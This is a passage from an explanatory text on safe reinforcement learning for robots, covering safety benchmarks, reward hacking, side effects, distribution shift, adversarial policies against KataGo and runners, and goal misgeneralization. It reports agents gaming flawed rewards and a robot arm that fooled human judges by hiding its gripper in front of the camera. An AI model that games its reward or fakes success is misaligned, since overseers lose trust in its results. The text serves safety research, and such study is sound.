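Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of these algorithms on the Safety Gym tasks. A simulated robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The layout changes in every run, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues set a limit of an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run.

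The table gives averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. The third column shows how far the trained policy exceeded the limit, and the last shows how often unsafe steps occurred over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit after training | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
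| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit by the end, but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO stayed far from the limit, contrary to its earlier results. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the original ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that Achiam and colleagues had used to tighten the constraint, so the two tests are not quite comparable.

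A training run of ten million steps could stay within the limit on average and still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues explain that standard algorithms without a replay memory or a model of the world "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

The results also suggest that more complex bodies make safe learning harder. The next table compares TRPO with and without the Lagrangian penalty on three robots.

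| Robot | Motors | Return without limit | Return with limit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 1.436 | 0.565 | 39% |
| Car | 2 | 1.158 | 0.374 | 32% |
| Doggo (four-legged) | 12 | 0.688 | 0.054 | 8% |

The algorithms could teach Doggo to walk and simpler robots to respect the limit, but they struggled to teach Doggo to do both at once. The number of motors may not be the only reason, since a walking robot also has to coordinate its legs. The experiments used only three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings, so small differences in either table mean little.

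Safety Gym robots sense their surroundings through lidar-like distance readings and other simple sensors. *HASARD* (2025) introduced a similar set of tasks in which the agent sees through a camera. It tested six popular methods and found major shortcomings in how they balanced task performance against safety.

### Learning without the accidents

The most common response is to let the system make its mistakes in simulation, as the developers of Swift and ANYmal did. Ray and colleagues expected developers to move towards training in the real world because people are hard to simulate. Developers of walking robots have so far moved towards simulation instead, but a person's reaction to an approaching gripper is still much harder to simulate than a rocky path.

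A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the methods that trained entirely inside such a model had no unsafe steps during training, compared with the roughly 50,000 for DrQ-v2. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models on movements simulated in a world model, and reports the highest average rate of safe success in its real-robot tests. But if none of the recordings shows the gripper touching a hand, the world model has to extrapolate what contact looks like and what leads to it. Learning a policy directly from recorded data has the same gap, and the agent can't test what it has learned by trying it.

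A third reply, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), returns to García and Fernández's idea of a safe starting controller. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent explore as long as a cautious controller could still take over. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the cautious controller then finishes the run. If the sum reaches the limit d, the cautious controller takes over immediately. For example, if the limit is 1, the cost so far is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.7, the sum is 1.1, so the cautious controller takes over.

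The new policy trains in a world model, where a run ends whenever the cautious controller would have intervened. The policy then receives only the return that the cautious controller is expected to earn, so it learns to avoid these interventions when it can safely earn more.

SOOPER needs no grid of states. Its theoretical safety margin contains a factor of 1 + √n for n state variables, but that factor only about doubles between the pendulum's 2 variables and the 14 that describe the arm's joints. Other parts of the margin may grow too, but this is still far better than needing 7 × 10³⁹ grid points. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on standard simulated tasks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

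The guarantee still applies to expected cost, so individual accidents remain possible. It also requires a controller that is already safe and a world model whose error margins contain the system's true behavior. SOOPER's experiments use neural networks for the world model. Developers can test the networks' error margins but can't prove them correct in every state.

Progress since Berkenkamp and colleagues has been uneven. Wendl and colleagues judge that methods with guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that handle complex tasks typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a policy that is safe at all times rather than on average, but their guarantee applies only once learning has converged. Their tests with neural networks still showed a few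 violations after training. Cao and colleagues, who blend the learned action with a safe controller's as the risk rises, did train on a physical machine, though only a cart-pole.

The obvious safe controller for the mug-serving arm stops the motors. An arm moving at one metre per second travels five centimetres between decisions, and further while it brakes, so it has to start braking well before it reaches the hand. Whether it brakes in time depends on how accurately it judges the hand's position from the camera image.

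## Rewards that leave out what matters

Even a robot arm that could always brake in time would do so only if it had been trained to. Safe-learning methods such as CPO and SOOPER take the cost function as given, so they limit only the harms that someone has thought of and found a way to measure.

When a task has few variables, a reward designer has little to overlook. A reward of 1 for every step that the pole on the cart stays upright covers nearly everything anyone wants from that task. The mug-serving arm's reward depends on where the mug is and whether the arm touches the person, but the bench might also hold a glass of water, a laptop and a hot pan. Each of these objects adds variables to the state, but nothing that happens to them changes the reward. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent with such a reward might cause major disruption to gain even a tiny advantage in its task.

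The optimal policy knocks the glass over every time, even if the advantage is very small. Suppose knocking it over saves the arm five steps, so it places the mug at step 95 instead of step 100. The return then rises only from 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 to 0.99⁹⁴ ≈ 0.39.

A penalty for touching the glass would prevent this, but the designer would need a similar penalty for everything else on the bench, and a real robot would need a way to measure each of those things.

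If a robot arm spills a glass of water while serving a mug, the spill is a side effect, because the arm still does its task. In reward hacking, the system earns reward without doing the task. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack bricks and rewarded it for raising the underside of a brick. It learned to knock the brick over, which also raises the underside. A more accurate description of stacking would fix that, but no description of serving a mug would protect the glass, because the glass isn't part of the task.

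### Circling bicycles and boats

Reward hacking is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent riding at random almost never reaches a distant goal, so they added extra rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. The agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer.

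The balancing part of the task has only five state variables and nine possible actions, and Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* solved it with a lookup table. An agent can therefore exploit a bad reward without a neural network or a complicated world.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that were not potential-based. A potential Φ gives every state a number, for example minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

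$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the agent earns 20 − 20 = 0 for a lap that brings the bicycle 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres away, compared with 20 under the original scheme. With discounting, all the terms along any route still cancel except those for the first and last states. If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change this total, so the shaping doesn't change the best policy.

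Potential-based shaping completely solves one part of the problem, but few roboticists use it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, notes that earlier tests of the method were mostly in grid worlds or low-dimensional systems, and that most successful robot learning has relied on shaping without its guarantee. The method also preserves only the behavior that is optimal under the original reward, which may itself be wrong.

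OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Human players generally finish the race anyway because they understand that this is the goal, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect it. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, hitting three targets just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

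### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

A designer can include the danger in the reward and still rank the outcomes wrongly. For example, a car on a 10-kilometre trip might earn 1 point for every kilometre and lose 3 for a collision (invented numbers, without discounting).

| What the car does | Progress | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Crashes halfway | 5 | −3 | 2 |
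| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crashing scores higher than staying parked. A penalty of 10 reverses that order but is still much too small. Over many trips, the total return is the number of kilometres driven minus 10 for each crash, so a car that crashes every 11 kilometres scores higher than a parked one. A designer who wants driving to score higher than parking only if crashes are at least a million kilometres apart needs a penalty of a million.

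In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and could calculate the necessary returns for nine of them. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. Even under the strictest reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score higher than staying parked. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, which the researchers say should not be judged by real-world standards.

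Small crash penalties are practical because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a penalty of a million, the agent may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the agent's driving improves.

The test involves only progress and collisions, so high dimension can't explain why so many rewards failed it. Dimension matters more for what designers leave out. Knox and colleagues list things a driving reward may need to cover, such as fuel, wear, traffic law, passengers' comfort and the effects on pedestrians and cyclists. At least 13 of the 19 papers instead used shaping to reward habits that usually go with good driving, for instance by penalising lane changes. That penalty discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

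All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning. Designers probably train the final agent for longer, and a stronger agent may find a flaw that the weaker ones missed.

### Whether capability makes it worse

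In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards, called proxies, and scored the agents on the "true" reward each proxy was meant to represent. The four simulated environments were motorway traffic, pandemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. They measured capability mainly by the number of weights in the agents' networks, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

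| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for illness too small | No | No |
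| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case used average speed as the reward in place of commuting time. The policy controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars and only one has to merge. If it merges, everyone drives at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 20 and the average over all 20 cars rises to 19, even though the passengers in the stopped car never get to work.

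A sudden change is hard to anticipate in testing because results from smaller networks give little warning of it. Checking beforehand that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together would not help much either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, they did, and the agents still exploited the proxy.

Five cases out of nine is less alarming given what counted as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true reward fell because they used more insulin, which costs money. A patient who could easily afford the extra insulin might well choose the larger network.

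The experiments also provide little evidence about camera images. Each controlled car in the traffic task observed only six numbers: its own position and speed, and those of the cars in front and behind. Riverraid was the only environment with images, and larger networks did not lower the true reward there. Some agents did exploit a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting. But longer training eventually lowered the true reward in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration lowered it in the traffic task, and more accurate infection data lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. Finer control and better sensing are much of what deep reinforcement learning offers a robot, although Pan and colleagues tested each in only one environment.

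They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. A detector should give a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do half the time. The detectors did so between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the task, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy reward and the true reward unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. It proves that, when the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, this is possible only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. In the second case, the proxy is as good as the true reward. The theorem holds for both a pendulum and a robot arm, and it doesn't predict how much harm an agent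 will do.

### Learning the reward from people

People can often recognise good behaviour they cannot express as a formula. They can compare recordings of an agent, and a neural network can learn to predict which ones they prefer. The agent then trains on the network's predictions. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from going round in circles.

But the learned reward is still a proxy, and agents have exploited it. Pan and colleagues cite 2018 Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents trained against a fixed reward network eventually achieved high predicted scores and low real ones. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on human judgments, and it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the target, so that it seemed to the people watching to have reached the target. Someone with the gripper's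 coordinates would have noticed immediately, so this failure came directly from judging a three-dimensional scene by its image.

More data may not reveal what people want either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, if someone is recorded serving mugs at a bench with no glasses on it, the recordings fit both a reward that penalises broken glasses and one that doesn't.

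*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of what happens when an agent optimises a learned reward:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here q is how acceptable the behaviour is, s is an irrelevant feature that the judges rewarded, and α is the weight on q. Suppose α is 0.7 and the judges liked fast movements. A careful way of serving the mug has q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, so it scores 0.69. A hasty way has q = 0.6 and s = 1, so it scores 0.72. The agent learns the hasty way, even though most of the weight is on q. The model was designed for programs that respond to prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot arm.

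Robotics research still uses human judgments. For instance, the simulated task from 2026 in which grass counted as unsafe ground comes from a study of learning from people's preferences and their stated reasons. Such reasons might help separate q from s, but people judging the robot's behavior can't object to damage outside the camera's view.

### Constraints and penalties for side effects

With an explicit constraint, designers don't have to decide how many kilometres of progress would offset a crash. A hand-written safety rule used during training helped Yang and colleagues' humanoid avoid obstacles. But a person had to write that rule, and a rule about obstacles protects a glass only if the glass is classed as an obstacle.

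A penalty for side effects is meant to cover harms that nobody listed. The simplest version penalises any difference between the current state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent would resist all change, including changes people make. For example, if the person at the bench picked up the laptop, the arm would have a reason to put it back.

A better version compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This avoids penalizing the arm for changes that people cause, but "nothing" is hard to define for a machine in motion. An agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

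Another idea is to penalise an agent's ability to influence its environment, which would discourage a cleaning robot from taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of this ability, empowerment, is based on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds very little to this measure, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty could even encourage an agent to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

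Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a further difficulty in experiments with SafeLife, a simple simulated game in which an agent moves among patterns that grow and change. In levels where new patterns keep appearing at random, they soon hide the evidence of any small disruption, as happens on a busy workbench.

All these penalties also depend on how the system measures change. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how it is described. A penalty based on raw pixels can count a dimming light as a bigger change than a moving hand, so it could penalize the arm more for casting a shadow on the bench than for getting too close to the person.

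## Failures when conditions differ from training

A policy learns only from the situations that come up in training, so it may fail in others even if its reward is perfect. The mug-serving arm might train for months at one evenly lit bench and then start work in a kitchen with low sun and a shiny worktop. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use "distribution shift".

### Empty cells and confident guesses

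Even after a year of non-stop practice, the arm would have visited at most about six in every million cells in a coarse grid of its joint states, and it would have seen a far smaller share of the possible camera images.

With a table, an engineer can find these gaps by having the program count the visits to each cell, and the arm can stop whenever it reaches a cell with a count of zero. A neural network has no cells and multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives. It therefore outputs an action in the same form for a familiar bench, an unlit room or static.

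The action can even look more certain far from the training data. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large ranges of input. Suppose the score for moving forward is 2x and the score for stopping is x, where x is a feature of the image that stayed between 0 and 1 during training. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives moving forward a probability of 73% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 10, although x is never near 10 in the training data. A network with only two inputs can make the same mistake, but an engineer can find it by plotting the network's output over the whole input range.

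### How one error leads to the next

If a policy errs with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in T steps is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

The table uses the arm's earlier error rate of one in 10,000. Its last two columns compare an arm that corrects every error at its next decision with one that never returns to familiar situations after its first error.

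| Operating time | Decisions | Chance of at least one error | Expected bad decisions, with recovery | Expected bad decisions, without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 11% | 0.12 | 69 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 99.9% | 7.2 | 62,000 |

The last column follows an argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and all T − t + 1 decisions from then on are bad. When εT is small, the expected number of bad decisions is about εT²/2, so doubling the running time roughly quadruples it. Real machines fall somewhere between the two columns.

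Failures when conditions differ from training are older than deep reinforcement learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to imitate a person steering a kart in a racing game. The controller was only a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Recording more laps by the person did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert supplies the correct steering for the situations the learner gets into, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

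DAgger works well when mistakes are easy to undo, such as a gripper drifting two centimetres. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little loss, the learner's total extra loss grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without extra assumptions no algorithm can avoid T² growth, even if it can query the expert during training. The assumption of easy recovery fails when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot arm spills hot coffee on someone.

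Reinforcement learning has an advantage here, because the agent runs its own policy during training and so encounters the results of its errors. But these are only the errors it makes under training conditions. If low sun makes the arm misjudge distances more often, the arm can end up in positions it never reached at the training bench. Checking single decisions won't necessarily reveal this. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand disturbances at every individual step and still become unsafe over a long run.

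### Changed scenes, cameras and hardware

The PR2's lower success rate with the bottle cap in changed scenes was an early sign of this weakness in robots that learn from images. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later examined much larger networks in far more detail. It tested ten vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, and changed one kind of condition at a time. The table shows success rates for three of the models. OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ learned by imitation, while RIPT-VLA was also trained with reinforcement learning.

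| What changed | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 73.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |

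The number of changed pixels is again a poor guide to how much performance will drop. A new background can change most of the image with little effect on performance, since the object still appears in the same place, whereas a new camera position changes how the object's place in the image relates to where the arm has to reach. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but that is debatable for the camera, which some tests moved by as much as 75 degrees around the scene.

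Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach. Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials per test, and found that two changes together reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict. Tests that vary one condition at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well a robot performs in a real kitchen.

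The robot itself also changes with use, as when someone bumps a camera or the gripper pads wear down. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept every task the same and changed only the hardware and its setup, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. Camera rotation, for example, ranged from 2 degrees at the mildest level to 25 at the most severe. Average success across eight models was 93% with the original setup, 91% at the mildest level, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the most severe. Moving the scene camera to a new position lowered success the most, to 45% at the middle level.

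Some of these faults leave the image unchanged. For example, if the calibration between camera and arm is wrong, every movement is slightly rotated. Seven of the eight models had average success rates between 46% and 78% under this fault. The eighth, X-VLA, succeeded 97% of the time, almost the same as without the fault. Cui and colleagues attribute this to X-VLA outputting the position the gripper should reach, which lets the controller keep correcting the remaining distance, while errors in commands such as "two centimetres to the left" can add up. But X-VLA succeeded only 30% of the time when the scene camera moved, so a design that is robust to one fault can be fragile under another.

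These experiments measured only whether tasks were completed. An arm that stops short of a soup can and one that sweeps the can off the table both count as failures, so the results show how often learned behaviour fails but not how dangerous those failures are.

### When the simulator is wrong

Deploying a policy trained in simulation to the real world immediately causes a distribution shift. Domain randomization reduces this shift, as it did for the robot hand's vision network, but designers can vary only the properties they have thought of and built into the simulator.

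The gap between simulation and reality is particularly hazardous because training removes safety margins that slow the task down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated arm moves at one metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops within 10 centimetres. Because later rewards count for less, the best policy brakes as late as it can, perhaps stopping one centimetre from a person's hand. If the real motors brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the arm needs 12.5 centimetres and hits the hand. A slower policy with more room to spare would have avoided the hand despite the same simulator error, but it would have scored lower in training.

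For a pendulum, an engineer can measure the mass, length and friction and estimate the effect of an error in each. A simulator for a robot arm at a bench also has to reproduce soft skin, reflections on a mug and a person's reactions. One response is to train on both simulated and real-world data. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) improves a vision-language-action model through reinforcement learning in simulation and adds a term to each update that keeps the model close to real-world recordings. As with world models, this helps only where the recordings cover the situation.

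### Tiny changes and strange opponents

The changes described so far were not meant to cause failures, but Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case. They trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms, including DQN and TRPO, and then altered every pixel very slightly in whichever direction would mislead the policy. In many cases, changes of at most a thousandth of the full brightness range cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot store changes that small, so a saved copy of the altered image would be identical to the original. Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. Changes calculated for one network often also worked against another network trained on the same game, though they were less effective.

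High dimension helps explain how such small changes can matter. Suppose each input can shift an action's score by only 0.0001. Three inputs can then shift it by 0.0003, while the Atari program's 28,224 inputs can shift it by 2.8 if they all change it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the score by about 0.017. A policy can therefore pass extensive tests with noisy images and still fail badly on a deliberately altered one.

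An attacker would usually need access to the camera's data to make such precise changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an opponent's misleading behaviour can be enough to make a trained system fail. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid robot tries to run past another. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then trained a new opponent against this fixed runner, for less than 3% as long. The new opponent never stands up but lies contorted on the ground, and it wins 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

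The runner fails because of what it observes. When the researchers replaced its information about the opponent's position with fixed values, it won 99% of its games against the same opponent. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone is not enough to cause the failure.

Gleave and colleagues also used a sumo game to test whether dimension matters. Their method worked much better between humanoids, where 24 numbers describe the opponent's joint positions, than between four-legged robots, where 15 do. This fits the argument about many small effects adding up, but a four-legged robot may be harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

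Adversarial training, which adds such attacks to the training data, protects against the attacks it includes. It cut the contorted opponent's wins to about 10%. A new opponent trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first originally had, although it had to trip the runner to do so.

Go provides a stricter test, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and see the board without error. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading program, by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts learned the trick and beat the program without a computer's help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

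- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero, but after further training it won 92% of games. That extra training took 8% of the computing used for the defence.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new attacker still beat it in 81% of games, with less than 5% of its training computation.
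- A program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, was open to the same kind of attack.

Searching more moves ahead helped KataGo, but one attacker still won 56% of games against a 2024 version that searched very deeply. Playing better than humans on average evidently doesn't guarantee a sound response to every position. Better vision wouldn't remove this weakness either, because KataGo doesn't use cameras.

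The experiments matter for ordinary safety, even though few people will deliberately try to confuse an arm that serves mugs. A deliberate search found failures that had not appeared in years of normal play or hundreds of millions of training steps, and a child playing near the arm might cause a similar failure by accident.

### Skill aimed at the wrong goal

A policy can also remain competent in new conditions but do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned from images with PPO, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to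 the end.

The CoinRun agent scores poorly on a correct reward, unlike the boat that circled a lagoon, which scored highly on a badly chosen one. During training, reaching the coin and running right always earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the data which one its designers wanted.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other environments. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze usually went for a yellow gem when offered a choice between the gem and a red line. Agents rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when they already had more than enough. An agent's two networks, the actor and the critic, can also learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to being next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made that wall passable,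 the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can do more damage. For instance, suppose a robot arm is trained to put a mug within a person's reach. If the person always sat opposite the arm in training, the arm may have learned to put the mug at that spot instead. When someone else leans over the bench there, the arm will accurately move the mug to that spot and hit them in the side.

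In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept relying on location until its target had appeared across a fairly large area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train in the changed levels without reward information from them.

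Engineers can vary the right features of the training environment only if they notice which ones stayed constant. If a task has four variables, such as the coordinates of an agent and its target, an engineer can scan the training data and see that two of them never changed. But camera images may contain hundreds of accidental regularities that nobody has listed.

Robot models show a similar failure. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup. This also casts doubt on the fairly good scores for reworded instructions in the table above, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores the instruction.

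### What better models have improved

Large vision-language-action models build on networks already trained on vast collections of images and text. This pretraining may help explain why some of them work well with new backgrounds and lighting, but it doesn't teach them how to move an arm from an unfamiliar position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared two designs that both kept their pretrained vision-language network fixed. The paper's own design scored 18 points higher on LIBERO-Plus, and the paper attributes the difference to how the pretrained network's output reaches the part of the model that controls the arm. That part still had trouble with unfamiliar object placements.

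Fei and colleagues varied the training data by adding more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions. The next table compares the resulting model with others on Fei and colleagues' full benchmark of 10,030 variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, a 2026 model, without any training on the changed conditions.

| Model | Starting pose | Camera | Background | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
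| OpenVLA-OFT, mixed version | 21.7% | 55.6% | 91.0% | 67.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied data | 30.3% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | 31.2% | 55.2% | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 60.8% | 65.7% | 94.1% | 80.0% |

Training on varied data nearly solved the camera problem but helped little with starting poses. Cui and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested a model trained on these variations. It did better than its predecessor when the scene camera moved or turned, but performed about the same on faults that leave the image unchanged.

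Changed starting poses no longer look like a lasting obstacle. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with them and 87.8% over all changes, which is rapid progress within a year. However, shifted viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult, and the failure rate rose nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% in the original conditions to 12.2% in the changed ones.

Reinforcement learning can improve recovery from errors, as the theory of compounding errors suggests. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared it with further imitation learning on a simulated task of picking up an object and putting it in a container. Training with PPO helped a lot when the starting positions changed or the object moved during the attempt. It helped moderately with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and not at all with changes in appearance. RIPT-VLA's poor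 results with new starting poses seem to contradict this. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues varied the positions of objects and containers during training, which gave their agent more practice at making corrections. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such reinforcement learning requires far more resources than imitation.

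More capable models have become better at handling ordinary changes that resemble their training data. The Go results give much less reason to expect that capability alone will stop a determined opponent. And however capable an agent is, it cannot tell which of two goals its designers meant if its training never distinguished between them.

If a model can't handle every situation, it would help to have an uncertainty estimate, a number that should rise when an input is unfamiliar. The Gaussian process provided one for the pendulum. For a neural network, researchers can instead look for unusual activity inside the network. Gleave and colleagues recorded a network's activity during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to it. The contorted opponents produced the least typical activity, but harmless opponents that moved at random produced activity almost as unusual,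 as did other normally trained opponents in humanoid sumo. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the attack would probably also stop many safe games.

Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random seeds and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can miss a mistake that all the networks share. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong goals across several seeds, so a group of CoinRun agents would probably all run past the coin, with no disagreement to serve as a warning.

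## Proving that a learned policy is safe

Verification can reveal a mistake even when several separately trained networks share it, because a proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. An ordinary computer can often produce such a proof for a system with two variables.

### Reachability with two variables

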